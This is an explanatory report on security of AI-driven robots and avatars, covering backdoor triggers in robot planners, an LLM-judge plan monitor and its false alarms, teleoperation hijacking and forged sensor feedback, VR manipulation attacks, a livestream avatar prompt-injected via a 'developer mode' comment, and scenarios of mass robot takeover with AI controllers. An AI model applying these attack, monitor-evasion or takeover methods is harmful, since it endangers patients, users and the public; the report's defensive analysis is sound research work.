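The earliest place to stop an attack is the input. A filter can check speech, text and images before the planning model receives them, and reject an explicit order to hurt someone. It is much less likely to catch a MuTRAP trigger, which can look like a meaningless word. A filter built for chatbots also lacks the context to judge many robot orders. For example, telling a robot to put what it is holding on the stove and turn on the burner is fine if it is holding a pot, but not if it is holding a cat.

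A program can instead check the finished plan. It then doesn't matter whether a jailbreak, a sign or a backdoor corrupted the planner, as long as the harm is visible in the plan. RoboGuard turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings and removes steps that break them. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), the Binghamton defence, uses a second language model as a judge, so nobody has to write the rules in advance.

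PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then examines one action at a time, along with the current state of the room and the actions so far. If it finds the action harmless, another language model call updates the description of the room, and the judge moves on. If it finds the action malicious, the robot stops. Updating the description is meant to help the judge catch harm that no single step reveals. For example, a plan might have the robot pour bleach into a cup, put the cup on a table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it.

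To test the method, the team wrote 91 harmful behaviours, ranging from fire hazards to throwing away a phone, and inserted them into 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator. In the easy cases, the harmful actions came together at the beginning or end of the plan, while in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separated them. Six language models served as judges.

The results were mixed. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. For the three judges that did best without PROTEA, reading the whole plan at once worked better than the new method:

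| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

When these judges saw one step at a time, they too often flagged harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away, or discarding clean towels, which is wasteful but not harmful. PROTEA helped the weaker judges much more. When given whole plans, LLaMA 3.3-70B caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral-8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and all three caught substantially more with PROTEA.

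False alarms would be a serious problem in daily use because nearly all plans are harmless. If harmful and harmless plans were equally common in the test, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean that it wrongly stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it read them whole and 43% with PROTEA. A household robot that refused 7% of its chores would annoy its owner, and if it refused nearly half, the owner would soon switch off the checker.

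Newer judges would probably do better, since the ones the team tested were small or already ageing. But Altaweel and colleagues measured detection on plans they had altered themselves, not on the output of a planner infected with MuTRAP, so the two papers don't show how often the defence would stop that attack. Their robot demonstration doesn't show this either, because in it the robot carries out a harmful plan and throws a medicine container in the bin. PROTEA also relies on an untampered judge and a correct description of the room, so a plan that uses bleach looks harmless if the camera mistakes the bleach for water.

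A vision-language-action model turns images directly into movements, which leaves the judge even less to check. The judge could still examine the instruction this model receives from the planning model above it, but a patterned sphere or printed patch may alter the movement even when that instruction is harmless.

### Limits outside the model

Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, advise developers to assume that attackers may control the language model and to be careful about which tools it can use. In a robot, those tools include motors. A separate controller between the model and the motors can enforce limits on force, speed and operating area, whatever commands the model sends.

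For speed, the rule can be as simple as this:

applied speed = the smaller of the requested speed and the limit

The controller keeps the robot's speed within a set limit, whether the request came from the owner, a QR code or a backdoor. An engineer can therefore test the limit without knowing any of the triggers or predicting what the model will do. The limit can greatly reduce injuries because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed. A 15-kilogram robot dog running at 3 metres a second carries about 68 joules, and limiting it to half a metre a second reduces that to less than 2.

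This works only if the limit is outside the model's control. Antipov reports that BT6 found a command in the Go2's firmware that switches off obstacle avoidance, and that certain combinations of assigned roles could disable object detection. If the model can turn off a protection, an attacker who controls the model can too. An intruder with root access might also change limits stored on the robot's main computer, so those limits belong on a separate controller that the main computer can't reprogram. Limits on area also need reliable position data, and a false satellite signal could make the robot miscalculate where it is relative to the boundary. A physical barrier or a fixed sensor that cuts the power doesn't have this weakness.

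Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The company's models are designed to stop when a person enters the robot's working area, but it warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory that needs such a guarantee has to get it from other equipment.

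A robot can do harm while staying within its limits on force and speed, because harmful actions often need no more of either than useful ones. An arm strong enough to cut an apple can also cut a finger, even at low speed. Pouring bleach into a coffee cup takes no more force than pouring milk. A robot can block an emergency exit by standing still, and one that helps a patient out of bed can cause a fall by letting go a moment too early, although letting go is a normal part of the job.

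Makers can narrow these gaps with rules for particular tools and places. A kitchen robot could keep its knife locked away unless someone is holding down a button, and the lock would work even if the model had a backdoor. The person holding the button could let go if they saw a hand on the cutting board, but the robot could no longer prepare fruit while its owner was in another room.

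## How avatars are hijacked and manipulated

An attacker can hijack an avatar by sending it false commands, or can leave the rightful operator in control but falsify what they see. If the avatar is a robot, either attack can injure someone. If it is a figure in a virtual world, the attacker may want passwords, private conversations or control over where the headset wearer walks. An AI-driven sales avatar has no operator to deceive, but viewers may be able to give it orders. Encryption prevents many attacks on the connection, but it doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the robot or headset, or has tricked someone into granting access.

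### Taking over a remotely operated robot

When a surgeon operates through a robot, a console measures the surgeon's hand movements and sends the measurements over a network, in some systems as a thousand small packets a second. The robot turns the measurements into motor commands. It sends back video, and sometimes readings of the forces on its instruments, which the surgeon uses to choose the next movement. An attacker can interfere with the data going to the robot or the feedback going to the surgeon.

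In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the commands sent to the Raven II, a research robot with two surgical arms. In their experiments at the University of Washington, twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard.

The attacker needed to send only one packet to take control of the robot. The robot accepted packets from any sender, but ignored any command with a lower sequence number than the last one it had accepted. The attacker read one of the operator's packets and sent a new one with a somewhat higher number. The robot treated the gap as ordinary packet loss, followed the attacker's command and discarded the operator's later commands as out of date. The attacker could also trigger the emergency stop by ordering an excessively fast movement, and repeat the order whenever someone tried to restart the robot.

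Delaying the commands was less obvious, since a real operator might blame a bad connection, but it was still disruptive. The three participants whose times the team published needed an average of 46 seconds to move the blocks without a delay and about five minutes with random delays of up to 0.7 seconds.

Participants coped better with altered commands. Four of the five who tried this test seemed to notice the attack. They adapted within about 1.5 seconds, even when the attacker had completely inverted the arms' movements. Random combinations of changes still made participants drop blocks or move the arms out of bounds. During surgery, 1.5 seconds of inverted movement inside a patient might cause harm.

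Bonaci and colleagues recommended authenticating every packet, so that the robot rejects commands from strangers. Encrypting the traffic took about 3 megabytes of memory and no noticeable processing power. Robot makers have had this protection available for over a decade, yet the control app of the Vision 60 robot dog still lacked it in 2026.

### Falsifying what the operator sees and feels

Bonaci and colleagues expected false feedback to be harder to produce than false commands but also harder to notice. They didn't test this, but later teams did.

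In *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024) connected two identical robot arms, one in Atlanta and one in Tokyo. A person moved the Atlanta arm by hand. The Tokyo arm copied the movement and sent back its position and any force it met. If the operator turns the Atlanta arm 30 degrees to the left, an attacker can reverse the command so that the Tokyo arm turns 30 degrees to the right. The attacker also reverses the data the Tokyo arm sends back, so it feels to the operator as if the arm has turned left as intended.

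The reversal leaves no trace in the signals because turning left takes the same torque as turning right. It doesn't work for up and down, since gravity pulls in only one direction.

The team had encrypted the signals with a method that lets a controller calculate with numbers it can't read. Unfortunately, the same property lets an attacker change them. An encrypted number m has two parts:

(c₁, c₂) = (gʳ, m × hʳ)

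Here g and h are public, r is random, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. An attacker who knows neither m nor the secret key can multiply c₂ by k, and the result decrypts to k × m. For example, k = −1 flips the sign of m, which changes a command to go left into a command to go right.

The researchers built the attack into their own control software rather than breaking into the connection. Each arm had only two joints. An operator watching the Tokyo arm through a camera would have seen it turn the wrong way, and an authentication code, which only someone with a secret key can calculate, would have revealed the altered messages.

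Authentication fails if the attacker replaces the data before the robot authenticates it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a real robot arm running ROS 2 with its security features switched on. The team assumed that the owner had installed a ready-made software package containing hidden malicious code. Of the 74.7 million downloads of ROS-related packages they counted, about 10% were from outside the main verified publishers.

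In one attack, malicious code sent the operator's commands to a simulator, where a virtual arm carried out the task. The operator's display showed the virtual arm's readings while the attacker steered the real arm. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials with the security features on and all 100 with them off.

A simulated arm holds unnaturally still, so the team added the small vibrations, friction and drift of a real one. They then tested the forged readings against four detectors:

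| What the detector checks | Attacks caught, plain simulation | Attacks caught, realistic forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Whether position, speed and force stay within normal limits | 3% | 2% |
| Whether the speed matches the change in position | 89% | 0% |
| Whether the joints shake together as they do in a real arm | 95% | 5% |
| Whether the readings vary over time like real ones | 87% | 13% |

Three of the four detectors work well against a careless forger but hardly at all against a careful one. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, so even the 13% may be of little practical use. However, Shen and colleagues forged only a still picture of the finished task. An operator with a live view from a separate camera could still have seen the real arm.

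The team proposes putting a secure chip next to each sensor to sign and number every reading before other software can alter it. This would expose the forgery, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from moving the arm, so the operator would still need a separate way to cut the power.

Small or gradual deviations are harder to detect. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added false joint positions to recordings from the surgical robot that Bonaci's team had used. Their detector could usually recognise a sudden false jump of 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip. It recognised a gradual change only once the change reached 1.3 millimetres, which is above the 1 millimetre they treat as the clinical limit.

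These figures overstate how well the detector would work in an operating theatre. They mean that it ranked a tampered recording above a normal one 90% of the time, but a working monitor has to either sound an alarm or stay silent. It would make that choice about 15,850 times an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt the surgeon about 158 times an hour. When the team fixed an alarm rate in advance, the detector could not reliably catch false joint positions of any size they tried, although the abstract presents the results as detection limits at an alarm rate acceptable in surgery.

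Some operators wear a virtual reality (VR) headset, which gives an attacker more ways to influence them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots, describes fake status messages and misleading route markings laid over the camera image. An attacker might also make the operator dizzy, so that they correct the robot's movements too late or too strongly. Such errors are dangerous on rough ground, where a walking robot may need rapid small adjustments.

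Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *False Reality*, used ultrasound to attack VR equipment without touching its software. The sound shakes the motion sensor in a hand controller, so the headset miscalculates where the wearer's arm is. People tend to trust their eyes over their sense of posture, so a wearer who sees the avatar's hand in the wrong place may move to correct it. A robot arm that copies the avatar can then make the wrong movement. The sound disturbed the avatar in 70 of 80 attempts on four headsets. It worked from up to about 2.5 metres away, so the attacker would have to hide a speaker near the operator.

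### Japan's cybernetic avatars

Japan's national research programme on avatars calls them cybernetic avatars, a term that also covers technology for extending a person's physical or mental abilities. JST's *Reliability-ensuring Cybernetic Avatar Infrastructure Allowing Interactive Teleoperation* forecasts that several operators will run more than ten avatars at once by 2030. An intruder who stole a session could then control several machines, and investigators might struggle to establish which operator had moved which one.

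JST's companion project on security and law, *Realization of a Society that can Use Cybernetic Avatars Safely and Securely*, lists operator impersonation, hijacked avatars, theft of private data and theft of skills as threats. Theft of skills is specific to avatars. A robot operated by a skilled worker may store detailed records of how that person moves, which a thief could use to copy the technique or imitate the operator.

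The project plans to check who the operator is, whether the avatar is genuine and under the right control, and whether the two belong together. JST calls the last check "notarisation". It matters because a genuine surgeon and a genuine robot might each pass their own check while an intruder relays altered messages between them. The avatar check would also have to cover software to catch an attack like the one by Shen and colleagues, in which the robot was genuine but one of its software packages was not.

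The project's manager, Shimpo, wants to develop "AI, Robot, and Avatar Law" as its own field. It would have to address a question that Bonaci and colleagues had already raised. If false force feedback leads a surgeon to injure a patient, a court may have to decide whether the surgeon should have noticed. *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars* (Shineha, 2025) finds that such questions have had too little discussion, and takes most of the issues it covers from related fields such as telepresence and virtual reality. The project's descriptions set out goals for 2030 but contain no test results, so they are evidence of its researchers' concerns but not of what works.

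### Stealing a virtual figure

*A Secure Authentication Framework to Guarantee the Traceability of Avatars in Metaverse* (2022) describes three attacks in virtual worlds. In disguise, the attacker copies someone's avatar. In impersonation, the attacker takes control of the real one. In replay, the attacker reuses old identity data to pass as the victim. Disguise doesn't require a stolen password, because other people judge an avatar by its appearance.

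AI makes avatar impersonation more convincing. According to *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse* (2025), chatbots can imitate an avatar's appearance, voice and behaviour on platforms such as Minecraft and Roblox. Many systems respond by checking personal information about the user, which gives thieves a new target. If that information includes a face or voice, a victim can't replace it after a theft the way they would replace a password.

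Photorealistic avatars copy the wearer's expressions using cameras in the headset. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (2024) warns that someone who gets hold of the headset could control the owner's avatar, so the system should ask for a PIN or biometric check. But a login check can't prevent impersonation when the owner cooperates, for example by letting someone else sit an exam in their place.

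*Rise of the Metaverse's Immersive Virtual Reality Malware* (Vondráček, Baggili and colleagues, 2023) describes a "man-in-the-room" attack, which let outsiders invisibly join private rooms in a social VR app. An attacker could use the same weaknesses to spread a worm from user to user and control the infected computers as a network.

### Steering the person in the headset

People wearing a headset can't see the real room, so an attacker can steer them by moving the virtual room. In the "human joystick" experiment, published in 2019, researchers shifted the virtual room by one centimetre a second while 64 people played games. They tried to steer each player to a spot 1.9 metres away and succeeded with 57. Only two players noticed that they were being moved.

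The attack moved 51 of 54 people without their noticing in four games that gave players a reason to stay near virtual objects, but only 5 of 10 in a game that did not. The researchers had switched off the warning that appears when a wearer nears the edge of the safe area. An attacker could do this only with malicious software on the computer running the headset.

Jiang and colleagues moved the safe area by using ultrasound to disturb the headset's motion sensor. In 15 runs, participants walked an average of 60 centimetres past the real boundary, far enough to hit a wall. The team also used software to imitate the effect for ten people familiar with VR. Only one noticed when the virtual room moved past at 80% of their walking speed.

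*The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) sorts physical attacks on VR users into "puppetry", which controls how the wearer moves, and "mismatching", which exploits differences between virtual and real objects. An example of mismatching would be a virtual chair where there is no real one.

An attacker can also replace everything the wearer sees. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a program that imitates the home screen of a Meta Quest headset. When the wearer leaves an app, the program opens the false home screen in place of the real one. Any app the wearer starts from there is a copy, so the attacker can record passwords and change what appears.

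All 27 participants typed their university ID into the fake browser, and only one voiced suspicion during the session. After the researchers explained the attack, 14 remembered oddities such as a cursor of the wrong size, while 13 had noticed nothing. Participants had more reason to be trusting than someone at home would, because they were using the researchers' headset and had already filled in the same form once. The one who voiced suspicion said they would probably have investigated outside a study.

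In a second study, 12 people talked with an interviewer in VRChat, a social app. For the last two questions, the attacker replaced the interviewer's live voice with recordings. Two participants became suspicious. Both were among the four who talked to the interviewer every day, so knowing the interviewer helped. One of the two had asked for a clarification and received no answer, but a current voice model could respond to such a request.

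The main version of the attack requires developer mode, a setting that lets people install software from outside the official store. Without it, the attacker must get a disguised app into the store, and the wearer can escape by pressing the home button. Yang and colleagues point out that Apple's Vision Pro doesn't allow developer mode. Meta's headsets allow it, and many owners turn it on for extra features.

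### Digital salespeople that obey their viewers

Some avatars have no operator to impersonate. In June 2025, an AI version of the Chinese influencer Luo Yonghao presented products on Baidu's shopping platform for more than six hours. TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025) reports sales of over 55 million yuan, about $7.7 million.

Such an avatar can answer questions because its language model receives viewers' comments along with the seller's script. Viewers can therefore attempt prompt injection in a comment. *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* (Koebler and Yang, 2025) reports that several AI streamers malfunctioned this way around the time of Luo's show. One was selling spa packages when a viewer's comment claimed to switch on a "developer mode" and told it to behave like a cat. The avatar read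 the comment aloud, meowed for 46 seconds and went back to its script.

This was a real incident, not a demonstration, although the only obvious damage was embarrassment. A viewer who can make an avatar meow might also make it insult customers or announce a false discount. The damage would be greater if the model could change prices or issue refunds itself. Sellers can limit the damage by keeping those functions in a separate program that ignores comments, and by checking each reply before the avatar says it. One viral case and a few similar reports don't show how many of these avatars are vulnerable, or whether anyone has used the method to steal.

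### Faces and voices made in real time

An attacker can also build a new avatar of a real person. In November 2025, the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared to host three livestreams at once, wearing different clothes and selling different products. *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* (Jiang, 2025) reports that merchants had cloned her face and voice with AI.

A seller can prepare much of such a video in advance, but someone posing as a robot's operator has to respond immediately. Face-swapping software works in real time by measuring the attacker's expression and head position in each camera frame, then generating the victim's face with the same expression and position. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Voice conversion keeps the attacker's words and timing but replaces the sound of the voice.

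The most likely way to use a fake avatar against a remotely operated robot is probably to call the people who control access to it. An attacker imitating a surgeon's or engineer's face and voice could ask for a new password or say that a colleague will take over the session. The attacker would then log in normally, and encryption would protect the attacker's connection too.

Voice cloning also weakens a safeguard that Bonaci and colleagues recommended in 2015, in which staff at both ends exchange a secret by phone or text message before an operation. A familiar voice was reasonable evidence of identity then, but it no longer is. Staff can call back on a number they already have, or require a physical security key. An attacker could also pose as the avatar and show the operator a convincing video that misrepresents where the robot is or what it is doing.

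### Checking who is in control

A login only establishes who started a session. To detect whether someone else has since taken control, a system can keep checking how the operator moves. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) treats each gesture as a word and each procedure as a sentence, and compares the sequence with the habits of known operators. With one-second samples, the method was right just over 70% of the time in a simulated VR task and 81% of the time on recordings of surgical exercises.

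At 81% accuracy, the system makes about 680 wrong decisions in an hour of one-second checks, far too many for each to stop the robot. A majority vote over 15 seconds is more accurate, but it would be right 99.7% of the time only if the errors were independent. They are not, because an operator who is tired or using an unfamiliar instrument moves differently for minutes at a time. Fifteen seconds is also long enough for an intruder to hurt a patient. The method is therefore better suited to prompting a second check, such as a request for a security key, than to stopping the robot by itself.

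An attacker with recordings of the operator can train a model to imitate the operator's movements. This is one reason to protect skill data, a concern of the Japanese project. The forged arm readings got past detectors, which suggests that characteristic movement is weak evidence once an attacker deliberately copies it.

A camera or headset can sign and number each piece of video, sound or movement data, much as the secure chip would do for a robot arm's sensors. The cryptographic check doesn't depend on how convincing a forgery looks and is almost never wrong, but it proves only which device produced the data. The camera may have filmed a screen showing a forged video, or the movements may come from someone who has borrowed the headset.

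A hospital could combine these methods by requiring a physical key at login, signatures on commands and video, and a fresh check whenever the operator's movements change. It would also help to have someone beside the robot who can see what it is doing and cut the power without going through the network.

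## Could an attacker take over many robots at once?

An attacker who finds the right flaw could probably spy through a whole fleet of robots or switch it off. Using a fleet to hurt people on a large scale is much harder, because the attacker also has to control how the robots move, and most robots in use (driverless vehicles are the main exception) are too weak or too specialised to do much damage.

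### RAND's warning

In September 2025, the American research organisation RAND published the gravest version of this scenario in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). The report starts from the growing number of robots and the possibility that AI will one day be able to do any intellectual task a human can, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). An adversary might use AGI to find a flaw that many robots share, seize control of them and let AI direct each one. Millions of robots could then be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". These robots would already be in homes, workplaces and traffic, so the threat would come from inside, as it does with disloyal employees.

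The paper sorts the possible harms by attacker:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty attack | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency using people, AI and robots | General warfare using people, AI and robots |

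Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of these harms is. They illustrate the worst kind with a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In this scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who know how to do the work.

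Besides hijacking robots, this attack would require someone to obtain explosives and load them. The attacker would also need control of three fleets (drones, road vehicles and locomotives), which probably come from different makers. If the attacker had an independent 30% chance of taking over each fleet (an invented figure), the chance of getting all three would be 2.7%. Blocking the roads is the more realistic part of the scenario because it requires only one large fleet of vehicles and no explosives.

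Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design, such as making a faulty robot move to the side of the road and wait. The middle layer is security against hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is laws and incentives, such as liability for makers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. The rules become stricter for more capable robots and more sensitive places, so a robot vacuum would be acceptable in most offices but not in a military command centre.

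Their suggestions include keeping AGI out of robots' control software, allowing updates only over a cable at an authorised charising station, and giving robots no more strength, speed or computing power than their work requires. Some of the ideas could backfire. One is for robots to carry a radio receiver for a safe-shutdown signal. If every maker used the same signal, an attacker who learned to send it could stop all their robots at once.

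They also concede that existing good practice for such machines could contain much of the risk "if properly applied", and that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. Most of the known robot flaws are basic ones that makers already know how to prevent, such as a missing login or an unsigned update.

### What a mass takeover requires

To take over a fleet, an attacker needs a flaw or password that many robots share and a way to reach those robots. The attacker's access has to last long enough to be useful, which may mean surviving a restart. A person, program or AI model then has to direct the robots. All of this has to happen before the maker reacts.

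Robots often share flaws, even when they look nothing alike. UniPwn worked on both robot dogs and humanoids, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code. Robots from different makers can also share a weak point. Unitree told Axios that the remote-access service behind the backdoor in its Go1 robot dog came from another company and was a "common feature among many robots on the market".

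How many robots an attacker could take over at once depends on how the attacker connects to them. The cloud flaw described in *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao's congress talk on jailbreaking the Unitree G1, let an attacker reach any G1 connected to the internet. According to heise, the researchers estimate that Unitree has sold more than 50,000 G1s, but how many were online isn't known.

The same team also found a flaw that attackers can use only within radio range, but it may last much longer. The G1's radio remote control used no encryption and relied on a two-byte code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so the researchers could try them until one worked. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so today's G1s may remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

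How long an attacker could keep control is harder to judge because researchers usually stop once they have proved they can get in. Restarting a robot removes a malicious program that exists only in its working memory. But if the attacker changes the stored software and blocks further updates, the maker may have to repair every robot by hand.

SharkNinja and Unitree took months to fix cloud flaws that researchers had reported privately. They would presumably react faster to robots misbehaving in public, because a maker can shut down its own servers and cut off any attacker who depends on them. According to RAND's paper, robots and AI users will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them, but nobody has to stop each robot individually if a few engineers can disconnect the whole fleet.

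### What each robot costs the attacker

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that take effort for each victim. Applied to robots, this gives a simple model:

cost per robot = F / N + c

F is the fixed cost of finding a flaw and building the tools, N is the number of robots the attacker reaches, and c is the extra cost per robot. All the inputs in the table below are invented. F is $200,000 for human experts and $20,000 with AI help.

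| Situation | Robots reached (N) | Extra cost per robot (c) | Cost per robot, human experts | Cost per robot, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fleet, shared flaw | 100,000 | $1 | $3 | $1.20 |
| Small fleet, shared flaw | 1,000 | $1 | $201 | $21 |
| Large fleet, but the maker closes the flaw early | 5,000 | $1 | $41 | $5 |
| Large fleet, attacker has to break into each robot separately | 100,000 | $500 | $502 | $500.20 |

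With these numbers, separate credentials raise the cost of taking over the whole large fleet from $300,000 to $50.2 million. AI makes almost no difference there, because it only reduces the fixed cost. It would help the attacker more if it lowered the $500, perhaps by tricking thousands of owners into revealing their passwords. Fast patching also raises the cost per robot, but cheaper flaw-finding cancels most of that increase. The small fleet may be the most worrying case, because AI makes it worth attacking robots that were once too rare to justify the effort.

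Separate credentials have this effect only if the maker limits each one to its own robot, which SharkNinja failed to do. By Herley's argument, an attacker who has to work on each robot separately will choose the most valuable ones. A robot in a minister's office might be worth $500 to the attacker even if one in an ordinary flat isn't.

### When a worm keeps spreading

A worm can reach robots that the attacker can't contact directly, because each infected robot attacks others. Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues demonstrated this in *IoT Goes Nuclear* with Philips Hue smart lamps, which infected their neighbours by radio. The researchers calculated that in a city the size of Paris, the infection would die out with fewer than about 15,000 lamps, or roughly 140 per square kilometre, but would spread across the whole city with more.

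The condition for growth can be written as follows:

R = m × p × d

Here m is the number of new vulnerable robots that an infected robot meets each day, p is the chance that it infects each one, and d is the number of days before someone cleans it. R is therefore the average number of robots that each infected robot infects. The worm keeps growing only if R is greater than 1. If R is less than 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of 1 / (1 − R) robots in total. These numbers are also invented:

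| Situation | m | p | d | R | Average total, starting with one robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 0.5 | 40% | 10 | 2.0 | Grows until few vulnerable robots are left |
| Owners clean robots after 4 days | 0.5 | 40% | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Owners have already patched 60% of robots | 0.2 | 40% | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Each robot has its own secret key | 0.5 | 1% | 10 | 0.05 | About 1 |

A maker can stop a worm without patching every robot. When R is 2, patching slightly more than half of them is enough. But a worm with an R below 1 can still make another attack worse. If an attacker first infected 10,000 robots through a cloud service and R was 0.8, the worm would bring the total to about 50,000 in a large enough fleet.

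The evidence for robot worms is thin. Laflamme's UniBLEed test with two G1s shows that p can be greater than zero but gives no evidence about m. Humanoids are rarely as close together as lamps, except in some laboratories and warehouses, so a Bluetooth worm is mainly a danger to a single site, at least for now. A worm that spread over the internet would not need the robots to be close together.

### AI models as controllers

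A hijacked robot can do simple harm by running a program written in advance. Qu and colleagues altered the software of a G1 robot so that it threw hard punches at a test dummy when it heard a code word. But a robot repeating a fixed sequence of movements can't search a building for someone or deal with an unexpected obstacle. An attacker who wanted to use thousands of robots for such complicated work would need either thousands of human operators or a capable AI model.

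General AI models can now do part of this work. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models' control of a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

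Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart every time. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. An attacker could therefore probably use a current model to walk a group of humanoids into a road, but would struggle to make them load a van with assorted objects.

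Real robots are harder to control, but models are improving quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

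A language model that responds too slowly to drive a legged robot's joints may still be able to control it through a separate program already trained to walk. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that driving the joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4. Even with the simulation paused between commands, no model got a collapsed G1 humanoid robot to stand up. Models did much better when they gave directions to the walking program.

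Commercial walking robots come with such a program, and an intruder who takes over the robot can use it. The AI model then only has to send occasional directions, and it can run on a distant computer. This makes RAND's suggestion of limiting the robot's onboard computing power less effective, although an owner can still cut the robot off from the model by disconnecting it from the network.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of language models controlling real robots. The best model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task cost about $115 and took about 30 minutes. Adding the $3 from the cost model brings the total to $118 per robot. Having 100,000 robots each complete one difficult task would therefore cost $11.8 million, which a state could afford but a criminal gang might not.

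The price may soon fall. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Both figures are extrapolations, and the higher one is based on only three months of data. The tests also don't account for people shutting a door, pushing the robot over or pulling out its battery.

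### Stopping, spying and violence

Stopping a fleet is the easiest kind of mass attack because the robots don't have to do anything skilled. One false command or faulty update may be enough. The damage depends on the robots' jobs. Few people would be harmed if every robot vacuum in a country stopped, but thousands of driverless cars stopped in traffic could keep ambulances from reaching patients.

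Spying takes somewhat more work, although the DJI and Shark cases show that one person can gain access to cameras in thousands of homes. The amount of data is a practical obstacle. If all 674,000 Shark vacuums that responded to the researcher had cameras and sent video at one megabit a second, an attacker would have to receive 674 gigabits a second. A spy would more likely collect floor plans and occasional pictures, then use AI to pick out homes of interest. Spying can also continue for months because the maker has no obvious attack to react to.

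Violence is the hardest to carry out because it requires strong robots near the victims and a controller that can operate those robots. The largest exposed fleets are vacuums and similar machines, which can trip someone but can't carry a heavy load. Humanoids can do more harm, but their batteries limit them. A robot with a two-hour battery could complete about four difficult tasks before recharging, at Playground's rate of 30 minutes each.

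Driverless cars have few of these weaknesses. They can run for hours, they already drive among people and they don't need hands to do harm. A two-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has about 193,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 80 joules for a 40-kilogram humanoid walking at 2 metres a second. A crash takes seconds, so a maker that reacts within an hour would be too late. An independent braking system that the main computer can't switch off would protect people better than a fast patch.

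### The maker's own update channel

A malicious update comes closest to giving an attacker everything needed to take over many robots at once. It can reach every connected robot from one maker, and it changes the stored software, so the intrusion survives a restart. The attacker can also program it to stay inactive until a chosen date, which leaves the maker little time to react once the attack begins. But an update can't lengthen a robot's battery life or strengthen its motors, so an attacker could use a fleet of hacked vacuums to spy on people but not to attack them physically.

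Digital signatures block forged updates from outsiders, but they don't help if an attacker gets into the robot maker's systems and has a malicious update signed there. Many software companies release updates to a small share of customers first. Doing the same with robots would expose an update that causes problems immediately, but not one designed to activate later. Requiring several people to inspect and approve the code before anyone can sign it makes secret changes harder.

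None of this protects customers from the maker, or from a government that can give the maker orders. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about China, where many leading humanoid makers are based. They warn that if Chinese companies became the main suppliers of robots to the United States, China might be able to use them for surveillance, sabotage and cyberattacks.

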